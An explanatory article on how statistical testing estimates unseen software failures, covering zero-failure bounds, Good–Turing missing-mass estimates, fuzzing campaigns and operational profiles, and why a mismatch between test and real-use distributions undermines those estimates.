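# How differences between testing and real use undermine estimates of unseen failures

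## What a test campaign can say about failures it did not see

Statistical testing estimates how often a system will fail in service. Testers run the system on many randomly chosen cases and use the results to estimate the probability of failure on the next case. Nuclear engineers have used it on reactor shutdown software, and developers of AI systems are now adopting versions of it because nobody can try every input such a system will meet. The results can also support estimates about events that never occurred during testing. A long run without failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate, and a count of the rarest cases supports an estimate of how much the tests have missed. Both estimates are based on the mix of cases that the testers used. If real users bring a different mix, the estimates can be badly wrong in service even when the calculations are correct for the tests.

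### Demands, failures and distributions

A demand is an occasion when a system must act, such as an input to a program, a trip for a driverless taxi or a user's turn in a conversation with a chatbot. A failure is a demand on which the system does not do what it should. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that require the system to shut the reactor down and keep it safe.

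Some demands are far more common than others. The deployment distribution, Q, gives the probability of each demand in real use, and the test profile, P, gives its probability in the test campaign. Nobody knows Q exactly before release, so engineers work from an estimate called the operational profile.

The probability of failure on demand, written q below, is the chance that the system fails on a random demand from a stated distribution. For a conventional program, it is the combined probability of all the inputs that make the program fail. The failures can be given a probability because it is uncertain which inputs cause them and when those inputs will turn up. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives this explanation, which engineers now widely accept. Some software experts used to object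 that a failure probability makes no sense for a program that fails every time on the same input and never on the others. Because q depends on how often the failing inputs turn up, it can differ between P and Q. The two values are equal only if the failing inputs have the same combined probability under both.

### A campaign without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability q on each demand, and testers run N independent demands. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − q)^N. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence against such a failure rate. A longer clean run is harder to explain away. To find how long it must be, choose a small probability α of being fooled and solve

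(1 − q)^N = α, which gives N = ln α / ln(1 − q).

With q = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the answer is 4,602.9, so 4,603 demands without a failure support the claim, at 99% confidence, that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands on average. The operator of the reactor that Littlewood and Wright describe chose a round 5,000 demands, which a simulator generated.

For small q the formula reduces to q ≈ ln(1/α)/N, or about 4.6/N at 99% confidence, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many failure-free tests. Bishop and colleagues recount how this affected the Sizewell B reactor in Britain, where the protection software was originally required to have a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure, and after a review of the plant's other safeguards the requirement became 1 in 1,000. Later testing supported the new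 requirement, whereas the original would have taken about 46,000 failure-free demands.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 99% confidence, in the classical sense, means a system worse than the limit would have at most a 1% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 99% probability that the system is good enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, which states how probable each failure rate seemed before testing. Using a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, Littlewood and Wright got 4,602 demands, only one fewer than the classical figure. They still warn against treating 1 in 1,000 as the system's actual failure rate, because the remaining 1% of probability could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1.

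### Types that have not turned up yet

The zero-failure bound uses only the fact that nothing failed during the campaign. Testers usually know more, and can assign each run to a type, such as the path it took through a program or the kind of traffic situation it involved. Some types will have appeared thousands of times, some once, and others not at all. The missing mass is the total probability of the types that have not appeared. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, illustrate this with an urn of coloured balls, where the missing mass after a number of draws is the share of balls in the urn whose colour has not yet been drawn.

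Estimating this looks hopeless, since the sample contains no example of what it lacks. The way in is through the types seen exactly once. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, sets out the reasoning. Take one test out of the record and pretend that it is the next test, still to come. Would its type have been new? If the type appears elsewhere in the record, no. If this was its only appearance, yes. Do the same for each of the N tests, and the fraction that would have been new is

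(number of types seen exactly once) / N.

This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. Good (1953) published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* as the chance that the next animal sampled belongs to a new species, and credited the formula to Alan Turing. Each pretend prediction uses N − 1 tests rather than N, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/N.

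A simulation in *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of The Fuzzing Book about testing programs with masses of machine-generated inputs (fuzzing), gives a rough idea of how well the formula works. It imitates the wartime codebreaking that led Turing to the formula. Each of 2,000 messages uses a three-letter key from a list of 17,576, and some keys are much more common than others. In one run, 1,009 different keys appeared, 802 of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

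Suppose that exactly 10 types appeared only once in a test campaign of 100,000 runs. The estimated missing mass is then 10/100,000, or 10⁻⁴. If testing continued in the same way, about one run in 10,000 would belong to a type the testers had never seen.

That figure rests on a count of only ten, and how far to trust it depends on what one assumes. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) compares several approximate intervals. One, based on the Poisson distribution, puts the missing mass here between about 0.5 and 1.8 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. For counts of this size, the paper's rule of thumb is to use an interval that also needs the number of types seen twice. With five such types, that interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 in 10,000. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is far weaker. McAllester and Ortiz proved one in 2003, and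 *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates it. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N). For 100,000 tests and γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.016, or 160 times the estimate itself.

These calculations also assume that the testers fixed the number of tests in advance. Testers who keep checking the estimate and stop when it looks low enough will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, constructed an upper bound that stays valid however often the testers check it. They tried it on records of AI coding agents at work, with failures sorted into 538 categories. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

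### Unseen types are not the same as unseen failures

The missing mass covers unseen types of every kind, and most of them may be harmless, since a program can take a new path and still give the right answer. The 10⁻⁴ in the example is a safe upper limit on failures that the tests missed only if each such failure would count as a new type. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 runs took the same path through a billing program, and on that path the program miscalculates for one date in a leap year. A run on that date would belong to a type the tests had already seen, so the missing mass would not include the failure.

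The Fuzzing Book closes this gap by splitting every type in two, one for runs that fail and one for runs that do not. As long as no run has failed, all the failing types are unseen, so the true missing mass is at least the probability of failure. But 10⁻⁴ is still only an estimate of that mass, with a margin of error, because the split changes none of the counts in a failure-free campaign and the leap-year fault adds nothing to the ten types seen once.

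If none of the 100,000 runs failed, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence, a lower figure than the missing mass gives. The missing mass is more useful when some runs have already failed, or when the testers want to know how much behavior remains unseen. Li and colleagues count only runs that fail in a new way, which suits a developer who has already dealt with the known failures and worries about the rest.

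The answer also depends on how finely the testers define their types. Merging types can lower the missing mass but never raise it, and a tester who put everything into one type would have no missing mass after the first run. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors by activity alone, which gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and more of the probability then lay in thinly covered types. Under a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five recordings. An estimate of missing mass therefore means little without the list of types or the rule for telling them apart.

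### What both calculations assume

The zero-failure bound and the Good–Turing estimate share four assumptions:

- each test is an independent draw from the test profile;
- the system stays the same throughout testing and afterwards in use;
- the testers recognise every failure and assign every run to the right type;
- the test profile P equals the deployment distribution Q.

Assuming independence is reasonable for a reactor protection system, where demands come far apart and the system resets in between, but doubtful where one bad input tends to follow another. Salako and Zhao use a model in which a failure makes the next failure more likely. If a system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, but each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, failures come in runs of about ten with long gaps between them. The chance of passing all 4,603 tests then rises from 1% to 63%. Dependence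 also harms the Good–Turing estimate. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) found that the plain version can do much worse than a modified one when each draw depends on the one before.

A repaired system is no longer the system that was tested. Littlewood and Wright point out that if testers fix each fault and start the 4,603 demands again, even a poor system will eventually pass. Under the stricter of their proposed rules, the next test is always longer than the one that failed. Even those rules rely on the assumption that a repair doesn't make the failure probability worse, and Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad repair could make it worse without limit.

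If testers miss half of the failures, 4,603 apparently clean results support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. For AI systems, the checker is often another AI model, and Li and colleagues correct for its mistakes by comparing a sample of its verdicts with trusted labels. On the coding sessions, this cut the trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943.

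The remaining assumption, that P and Q match, is the one at issue from here on. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a toy example to show how it can fail even when the testers make no mistakes. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the proportions and reports 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier would get 90.7% right on a random sample of German cats and dogs. Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting the results, because they had measured the accuracy on each animal and could look up the ratio. Testers can't do this for a type that no test has produced, because they have no measured failure rate for it and often no reliable frequency either.

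## Why the estimate belongs to the test generator

Fuzzing shows clearly how the choice of tests affects the estimate. A typical fuzzer takes a few sample files, randomly flips bits, deletes blocks or inserts extreme values, and runs the program on the result, often more than a thousand times a second. Engineers use it because mangled inputs are good at breaking programs, not because they expect users to send such files. Since the test profile P in fuzzing is itself software, an engineer can replace it without changing the program under test and see what happens to the estimate.

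### Program paths as species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) took the statistics for this from ecology. Ecologists surveying rainforest insects can't catch them all, so they trap a sample, sort it into species and use the rarest ones to estimate how much the traps have missed. Böhme treats each generated input as a trapped insect and the path it takes through the program as its species. A species is common if the fuzzer is likely to generate inputs that belong to it. Böhme calls the missing mass the discovery probability. Crashing runs count as separate species, so until something crashes, the discovery probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The limit covers only the errors that the checking tools can detect.

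The main example is a run of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to decode JPEG images. A second tool made the program crash whenever an input caused a memory error. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths and no crashes, and the latest path was 18 minutes old. After 24 hours it had found only about 150 more paths, but the latest was 31 seconds old. An engineer who judged by the time since the last discovery would have thought the run was nearer its end at 12 hours than at 24.

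The Good–Turing estimate gave a steadier answer. At 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path was 7 in a million. At 24 hours the figures were 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths:

95 / 124,800,000 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, or about 8 in 10 million.

That is one new path for every 1.3 million inputs, or one every 15 minutes at AFL's speed. Böhme advised that the engineer should probably stop at this point. But the run went on for a week and 973 million inputs, still without a crash.

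### What the 8 in 10 million refers to

The figure estimates the probability that AFL's next input, generated from the same seed files and by the same mutation rules, will take a path through this version of libjpeg-turbo that none of the first 124.8 million inputs took. Different seed files or mutation rules would change that probability. Böhme notes in a footnote that the population is the set of inputs AFL can generate from the available seeds and mutations, and that all the statistical claims hold only for that population. Ecologists have the same problem with light traps, which catch few of the insects that aren't attracted to light.

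The estimate applies to the inputs AFL generates, not to the photographs people open. Suppose a path comes up in one in a billion AFL inputs but in one in every 1,000 files that users open. AFL has an 88% chance of missing that path in 124.8 million inputs. If AFL misses it, the probability that the next user's file takes an untested path is at least 1 in 1,000, which is over 1,300 times the estimate, even though the estimate could still be perfectly accurate for AFL.

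The zero-failure bound is no more reliable. A run of 124.8 million independent inputs without a crash would put AFL's crash rate below 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ at 99% confidence. But if the path in the example always crashes, users still see a crash once in every 1,000 files.

The estimate can also be too high for real use. Perhaps all 95 of the rare paths come from mangled files that no camera or photo editor would produce, in which case users may run into something new far less often than AFL does. An engineer can't tell from the AFL record which of these situations applies.

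*Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a Microsoft Research blog post, describes a team that runs a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of inputs until it seems to have found every bug. The next day, someone brings in a new fuzzer written in five lines of Python, and it finds many good bugs. The post concludes that the chance of discovering a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the product.

This is an anecdote with no counts, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose a program contains 200 bugs. The old fuzzer hits each of the 100 easy ones about once in a million inputs, and each of the other 100 about once in a trillion. After 100 million inputs, it has almost certainly found all the easy bugs and probably none of the rest. Its chance of finding a new bug on the next input is now 100 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 10 billion, so an engineer would be right to say that this fuzzer has little left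 to find. A new fuzzer that hits each of the remaining bugs once in a million inputs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one on its first input. At a thousand inputs a second, it finds the first in about ten seconds.

The post uses a similar model, with one group of common bugs and one of rare bugs, to argue that nobody can predict the total number of bugs from a fuzzing record, however long. It recommends using more kinds of fuzzer rather than running one for longer.

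### Fuzzers that change their own distribution

The fuzzer discussed so far draws inputs from one fixed distribution, but AFL's distribution changes as it runs. When an input takes a new path, AFL keeps that input and mutates it later along with the original seeds, which makes neighbouring paths more likely. Engineers call this coverage-guided or greybox fuzzing. It works well for finding bugs, but it breaks the Good–Turing estimate's assumption that the next input comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

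The libjpeg-turbo run shows the effect. Shortly before the six-hour mark, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then AFL reached a new region of the program, and the count rose sharply to about 5,100 by the end of the day. Böhme expected such surges to become rarer and smaller as a campaign went on, and the bias to shrink with them.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzers systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer is guided. If an engineer stops when the estimate falls to the permitted level, the campaign may have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to fall that far. They proposed two kinds of replacement. One counts single appearances only since the fuzzer last added to its collection of seeds. The other keeps a separate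 record for each seed and averages the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each one.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both methods on eight real programs. The method that starts afresh with each new seed gave estimates about 2,600 times too low on average. The seed-by-seed method's estimates were about 70 times too high, which is at least a cautious error. Neither method closely estimates what a guided fuzzer will do next, let alone what will happen in real use.

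One proposal for judging when the bias is small enough to ignore is to wait until the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In Böhme's example, after a day, 95 elements had still been seen only once and 42 twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, have set out a plan to test the proposal by comparing guided with unguided runs and by using artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. They warn that the bias may shrink, level off or grow again during a campaign.

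Lee and Böhme's measurements also allow a direct comparison of two generators on one program. They ran a successor of AFL on the database program SQLite, with its guidance off in one set of runs and on in another. At various times they measured the share of subsequent inputs that reached code not yet covered. Averaged over the day, this share was about 1 in 10,000 without guidance and nearly 1 in 10 with it. Part of the difference arises because a guided fuzzer keeps returning to new code it has found. Even so, the discovery probability changed more than 900-fold on the same program.

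### When one input reaches many new pieces of code

Lee and Böhme mainly study an error in the opposite direction. Many tools record which blocks of code an input runs through, rather than treating its whole path as one type. A single input can then add hundreds of blocks to the list of those seen once, because a program that enters a new branch has to run the blocks that follow. The plain Good–Turing formula counts each of those blocks separately.

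They illustrate this with an imaginary program. After 99 inputs, four blocks have appeared exactly once. The hundredth input enters a long branch for the first time and raises that count to 1,021, so the formula gives 1,021/100, or 10.21. This could be an estimate of how many new blocks the next input will reach, but it can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. Their correction counts inputs instead of blocks. Only three of the 100 inputs contain a block that appeared once, so the corrected estimate is 3%. Böhme's 8 in 10 million doesn't need this correction, because each input in that example takes only one path.

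On real programs the difference can be large. With guidance off, the actual discovery probability for SQLite fell to 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after seven minutes, and the plain one after almost six hours. Across the eight programs, the correction cut the median error to about a fifth. In a separate test on four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, both estimates overstated the chance of finding a new bug, since most newly reached code is harmless. The plain estimate was too high by factors of roughly 125 to 3,600, and the corrected one by factors of roughly 40 to 350. An engineer who uses such an overestimate to decide when to stop wastes computing time but doesn't underestimate the fuzzer's chance of finding another bug.

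To find the "actual" discovery probability, Lee and Böhme ran the same fuzzer for as many inputs again and counted how many reached new code. This is the right measure for deciding whether another day of fuzzing is worthwhile, but it includes no queries from SQLite's users. Even if an estimator had no error on this test, users could still reach new code at a quite different rate from the one it predicted. Accounting for guidance and linked code improves the estimate of the missing mass under P, but it doesn't change the distance between P and Q, and further fuzzing can't reveal how large that distance is.

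### Finding faults and measuring reliability

People build fuzzers to find faults, and a test profile that differs from ordinary use can help with that, since ordinary use mostly repeats what already works. But when the goal is to measure reliability, the profile has to match ordinary use, because the result is supposed to be the rate at which users will see failures.

Suppose a program has one fault that affects 1 in 1,000 user demands and another that affects 1 in a million. Testers who draw 5,000 random demands from the deployment distribution have a 99% chance of hitting the common fault and a 0.5% chance of hitting the rare one. Now suppose a fuzzer reverses these frequencies, so that 1 in 1,000 of its inputs triggers the fault that is rare for users and 1 in a million triggers the common one. After 5,000 inputs, it has very probably found the rare fault and missed the common one. The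 developers fix the rare fault, and the program still fails on about 1 in 1,000 user demands.

A fuzzer that often hit both faults would do better than either campaign, because the developers could then repair both. So fault-finding can leave a program more reliable than testing under realistic use does, but it doesn't measure how reliable the program has become. Counting the bugs found and fixed doesn't help much either, unless someone knows how often users would have encountered each one.

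An attacker doesn't sample from ordinary use. Someone who wants to break into a browser will search for an image file that corrupts its memory and send it on purpose, so a fault that ordinary users would meet once in a trillion files may still be urgent. The manufacturer's fuzzing record doesn't represent what attackers do either, because they can run different fuzzers, and Microsoft Research points out that well-funded groups will keep going long after a manufacturer has stopped to save money.

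Engineers can build a generator that imitates users, and Böhme's framework allows this as long as the generator doesn't change how it samples during the campaign. The discovery probability would then also apply to real use, to the extent that the imitation is accurate. Engineers can't check that accuracy from the statistics, because the formula is the same whichever generator produced the inputs.

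*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random testing with information about how likely different inputs are and with prior assumptions about the program's failure rate. Because the input distribution is an explicit part of the calculation, an analyst who learns that users behave differently from what the testers assumed can adjust the estimate.

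That is a real improvement over a single number that leaves P implicit, but the adjustment needs test results for the inputs that have become more important. The simplest Bayesian formula of this kind goes back to Laplace. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, n tests without a failure give an expected failure probability of 1/(n + 2). This is about 1 in 5,000 for a class of inputs with 5,000 clean tests, but 1/2 for a class with no tests, which is just the average failure rate under the analyst's starting assumption. If users send many inputs from the untested class, the adjusted estimate will depend largely on that assumption.

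### Blind-spot mass and the data behind it

People are unlikely to mistake a fuzzer's test inputs for ordinary use, but they can more easily make that mistake with a dataset of real people. One example is the blind-spot mass, which Pal and colleagues proposed in April 2026. They define it as the total probability of all types with fewer than τ examples among n samples. With τ = 1 this is the ordinary missing mass. With τ = 5 it also includes types with one to four examples, because they reason that a machine-learning model needs several examples of a situation before anyone can rely on it. They present the result as the share of the deployment distribution in which the model lacks enough data, and report about 95% for both wearable sensors and hospital admissions.

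The definition assumes that the samples are independent draws from deployment, but one of the wearable datasets doesn't meet this assumption. It contains 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, which a company collected while validating a device. Forward and backward falls account for 122 recordings each, so falls make up 14.6% of the data. Wearers fall far less often than that in real use, and the proportion reflects only how many falls the collectors chose to record. Yet the paper uses this proportion as the operational probability, including in an example that weights each activity by its danger and gives falls the largest contributions.

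The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, but its results use the observed frequencies directly. A type that makes up 2% of the sample gets a probability of 2%, and a type that never appeared gets a probability of zero. This calculation would always put the missing mass at zero, however small the sample. The reported 95% is the share of the collected examples that belong to small groups, and it leaves out everything the collectors never recorded.

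The hospital data are closer to real use because the 275 admissions in the public demonstration set actually happened. Pal and colleagues grouped them by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. The reported figure of 0.949 corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions falling in groups of fewer than five. The other 14 could form at most two groups that reached the threshold of five. With so few patients and such fine categories, a result near 100% was almost unavoidable.

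Pal and colleagues see the matching 95% figures as evidence of a general property of machine learning in deployment. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because coarser diagnosis groups would have lowered the hospital figure and a finer division of the sensor data would have raised the sensor figure.

A model also doesn't necessarily fail on types with few examples. The paper correctly splits overall accuracy into accuracy on well-supported types and accuracy on thinly supported ones, each weighted by its share of the probability. But a model may do well on the thinly supported types if they resemble the others. For example, it may still recognize walking when the sensor is at an unusual angle.

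The measure can still show a developer which situations have little data and where to collect more. To draw conclusions about deployment from it, a hospital would need a random sample of the patients on whom it will use the model. It would also need to count the diagnosis groups that appear only once, so that the estimate allows for those that haven't appeared at all.

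## How engineers describe expected use

The makers of a new product have no users to sample, so they have to write down an estimate of what people will ask the product to do and how often. This estimate is called the operational profile. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, and his colleagues introduced the idea in 1987 to make tests resemble real use, as Musa (1996) recounts in *The Operational Profile*. The standard account of how to build one is Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*.

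### Why frequency matters more than the number of faults

Some of the best evidence for testing by expected use comes from IBM. Ed Adams examined every failure report on nine of the company's most widely used products over several years, and published the results in 1984. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, which group the faults by how long a user would take, on average, to run into each one. In the rarest group, which held 33.4% of the faults, each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Only 1.0% of the faults would each cause one about every five years. Failures this rare could be observed because a product running at 10,000 sites builds up 5,000 years of use in six months. The rarest group's share was similar in all nine products, ranging from 31.2% to 34.3%.

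Take a product with 1,000 faults in these proportions. It has 334 of the 5,000-year faults and ten of the five-year faults, and for a single user they cause

334 × 1/5,000 ≈ 0.07 failures a year, and

10 × 1/5 = 2 failures a year.

The ten faults cause about 30 times as many failures as the 334. All 1,000 faults together cause about 8.4 failures a year. Repairing all 334 would lower that total by less than 1%, while repairing only the 14 faults that cause the most failures would cut it by more than half. Repairing the 334 might even increase the total, because Adams found that most failures came from faults that programmers had introduced while trying to fix something else.

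Cobb and Mills calculate that testing by expected use improves reliability about 21 times as fast as testing designed to cover every path through a program. They assume that path-covering tests are as likely to hit a rare fault as a common one, which is a rough guess. The argument from Adams's data doesn't depend on this assumption.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines the size of a fault as the probability that a demand will trigger it. It measures testing by the total size of the faults removed, minus the size of any that the repairs add. A fault's size therefore depends on how people use the software as well as on the code. If one customer relies every day on a feature that everyone else ignores, a fault in that feature that would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of average use could cause one every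 week for that customer.

### From customers to operations

Musa's procedure starts with the people who buy the system and works down to the tasks that the program carries out:

1. List the kinds of customer who will acquire the system, and estimate what share of its use each will account for.
2. Divide each customer's use among kinds of user, such as office staff and the technicians who maintain the system.
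3. Identify the system modes, which are conditions with their own pattern of use, such as normal traffic, overload and maintenance.
4. List the functions that users need in each mode, described in the users' own terms, and estimate how often they need each one.
5. Work out which operations the program performs to provide those functions, and give each operation a probability.

To estimate how often an operation will occur, engineers multiply each customer group's share of total use by the operation's share of that group's use, then add the results. Suppose businesses account for 40% of the use of a call-forwarding service and households for 60%, and that fax calls make up 30% of business use and 5% of household use. The probability of a fax call is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15. If businesses turn out to account for 60% of use, it rises to 0.20, so a mistake about who will buy the product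 can also make the estimated frequencies of operations wrong.

Musa's own example is a call-forwarding service called Fone Follower, adapted from an AT&T project. Subscribers enter the phone numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their voice and fax calls. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if they have one, and then voice mail. The probabilities below come from Musa (1999), *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, and the last column shows each probability multiplied by 500 tests.

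| Operation | Probability | Expected tests out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 90 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 75 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 60 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 | 50 |
| Audit a section of the phone number database | 0.009 | 4.5 |
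| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

To draw a test, a computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and read down the table. A number below 0.18 gives the first operation, one between 0.18 and 0.35 gives the second, and so on. Over many draws, each operation comes up about as often as its probability implies.

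The tester must still fill in the details of each call. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article, Musa groups the possible values into classes that the program handles differently, such as forwarding numbers within the local calling area, and picks each class with equal probability. This makes the test profile differ from real use even if every number in the table is right. If there are three classes of forwarding number and 90% of real calls go to local numbers, only a third of test calls will go to them.

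Recovery from a hardware failure poses another difficulty, because it would come up only once in a million tests on average. Musa therefore gives critical operations more tests than their frequency warrants. That makes sense for finding faults, but anyone estimating a failure rate from the results has to correct for the extra tests. Without the extra tests, there may be almost no evidence about the rare operation. In Musa's example of an acceptance test, the goal is at most four failures per million calls, and the software passes when its third failure occurs after 1.25 million calls. Hardware recovery would come up about once in 1.25 million operations drawn from the table, so the software could pass even if recovery never worked.

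Littlewood and Strigini cite Musa's estimate that building a profile takes about two person-months for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code. They also report Musa's results from an AT&T telephone system, where 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release, although the team had introduced other quality measures at the same time.

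### Where the probabilities come from

According to the StickyMinds article, data on use often exist on the business side of a company, where software engineers may not think to look. The company may have usage records from an earlier release or a similar product. If the product is new, somebody has usually written a business case that estimates how much customers will use each function. Without any of these data, the engineers make a reasonable guess.

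Records of an earlier version describe what people actually did, but only with the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a new feature can also change how often people use the existing ones. This matters most in systems where only some functions are critical to safety. A change to a minor function could lead operators to use a critical one differently, and so alter its failure rate even though its code is unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers may sometimes need to estimate the profile again after even a small change.

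A business case includes forecasts, but its purpose is to show that the product will make money. The forecasts are likely to be most careful about the functions customers pay for, and the business case may not mention hardware recovery at all.

Engineers who know a physical plant well may be able to judge how often it will need each function of its control software. Littlewood and Strigini are less hopeful about predicting the use of systems that work closely with people, such as management information systems, because users often use new functions in ways nobody foresaw. Even a forecast that was reasonable for how people worked before they had the product may then be wrong.

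All three sources provide little information about rare operations. If a log of a million operations contains no hardware failures, the 95% confidence interval for their rate still runs from zero to about 3 in a million. Experts have seldom seen enough of these events to narrow that range much.

A list of separate probabilities causes a different kind of error, because it leaves out how the inputs are connected. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that reads descriptions of hospital patients. If 45% of the patients are men and 10% of all patients are pregnant, a test generator that treats the two facts as independent will describe 4.5% of its patients as pregnant men. That mistake is obvious, but few people would notice if a generator spread hardware failures evenly over the day when they actually came mostly under heavy load. Replaying recorded sessions preserves such connections.

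An average failure rate may be accurate and still not match any user's experience. If half of a spreadsheet's users meet a failure once in 100 operations and the other half once in 10,000, the average is about once in 200, which is wrong for both groups. A manufacturer can still use the average to predict the total number of complaints, but it doesn't help the operator of a dangerous plant, who needs a licence for that particular plant. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend a separate profile in such cases.

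### How much a wrong profile matters

Littlewood and Strigini note that, in theory, errors in the profile can push an estimated failure probability to any value between 0 and 1. Musa (1994) examined how much these errors matter in practice in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*. Surveying the field three years later, Littlewood and Strigini reported that some authors expected realistic errors to have only a small effect on the estimate. They themselves thought there was too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations were safe.

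A large error in the estimated frequencies can do less harm than a small one, because the effect depends on how much failure rates differ between operations. The overall failure probability is the sum of each operation's frequency multiplied by its failure rate, so if every operation has the same failure rate, the frequencies make no difference. Suppose fax calls fail 8 times in a million and everything else fails 4 times in a million. If fax calls are 15% of use, the overall rate is 4.6 per million. If they turn out to be 20%, it is 4.8, so a one-third error in the frequency of fax calls changes the overall rate by about 4%.

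Suppose that hardware recovery fails half the time. At Musa's frequency of one in a million, it adds 0.5 failures per million operations, for a total of about 5.1. If the hardware actually fails once in 100,000 operations, recovery adds 5 failures per million and the total nearly doubles. The second error is less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but it affects an operation that often fails and that ordinary testing would hardly ever reach.

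Errors in the profile matter more when the claimed failure rate is lower. If the profile leaves out a kind of demand that arises once in 100,000 times and always causes a failure, a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 is off by 1%, but a claim of 1 in a million is off by a factor of about ten. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini doubt that statistical testing could support claims of extremely low failure rates, even with enough time to run the tests.

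Profile errors have made reliability predictions inaccurate in practice. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system that its developers tested according to an operational profile. When customers tried a preliminary version, its measured reliability differed from the prediction. The developers attributed the gap to differences in the profile, so they revised their system tests.

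Musa nevertheless argues that a profile with errors is far better than none. The argument is strong when the goal is to find faults. As long as the profile ranks operations roughly correctly, the common ones will get most of the tests, and if a deadline cuts testing short, the team will already have tested what people use most. But a correct ranking isn't enough to estimate the failure rate, because the estimate uses the frequencies themselves.

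Engineers can also plan for not knowing the profile. In *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013) present a method in which the tester gives a range for how often users will need each part of a program. The method then chooses the tests that give the best result under the worst profile in that range. In their numerical examples, this gave steadier reliability than relying on one estimated profile. The real profile must still lie within the range. The model also assumes that the tester knows how many defects each part contains, which no tester does, so it is more useful as a way to think about the problem than as a procedure to follow.

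### The protection system at Sizewell B

The Sizewell B reactor is about as favourable a case as statistical testing is likely to get. Completing 5,000 simulated demands without a failure is just enough to support the claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that the statistical tests were an afterthought, which the engineers ran with the licensing authority's support in addition to the tests that the licence required. Building the test equipment, including a satisfactory simulator of the reactor, was the expensive part, and organising the tests statistically added little to the cost.

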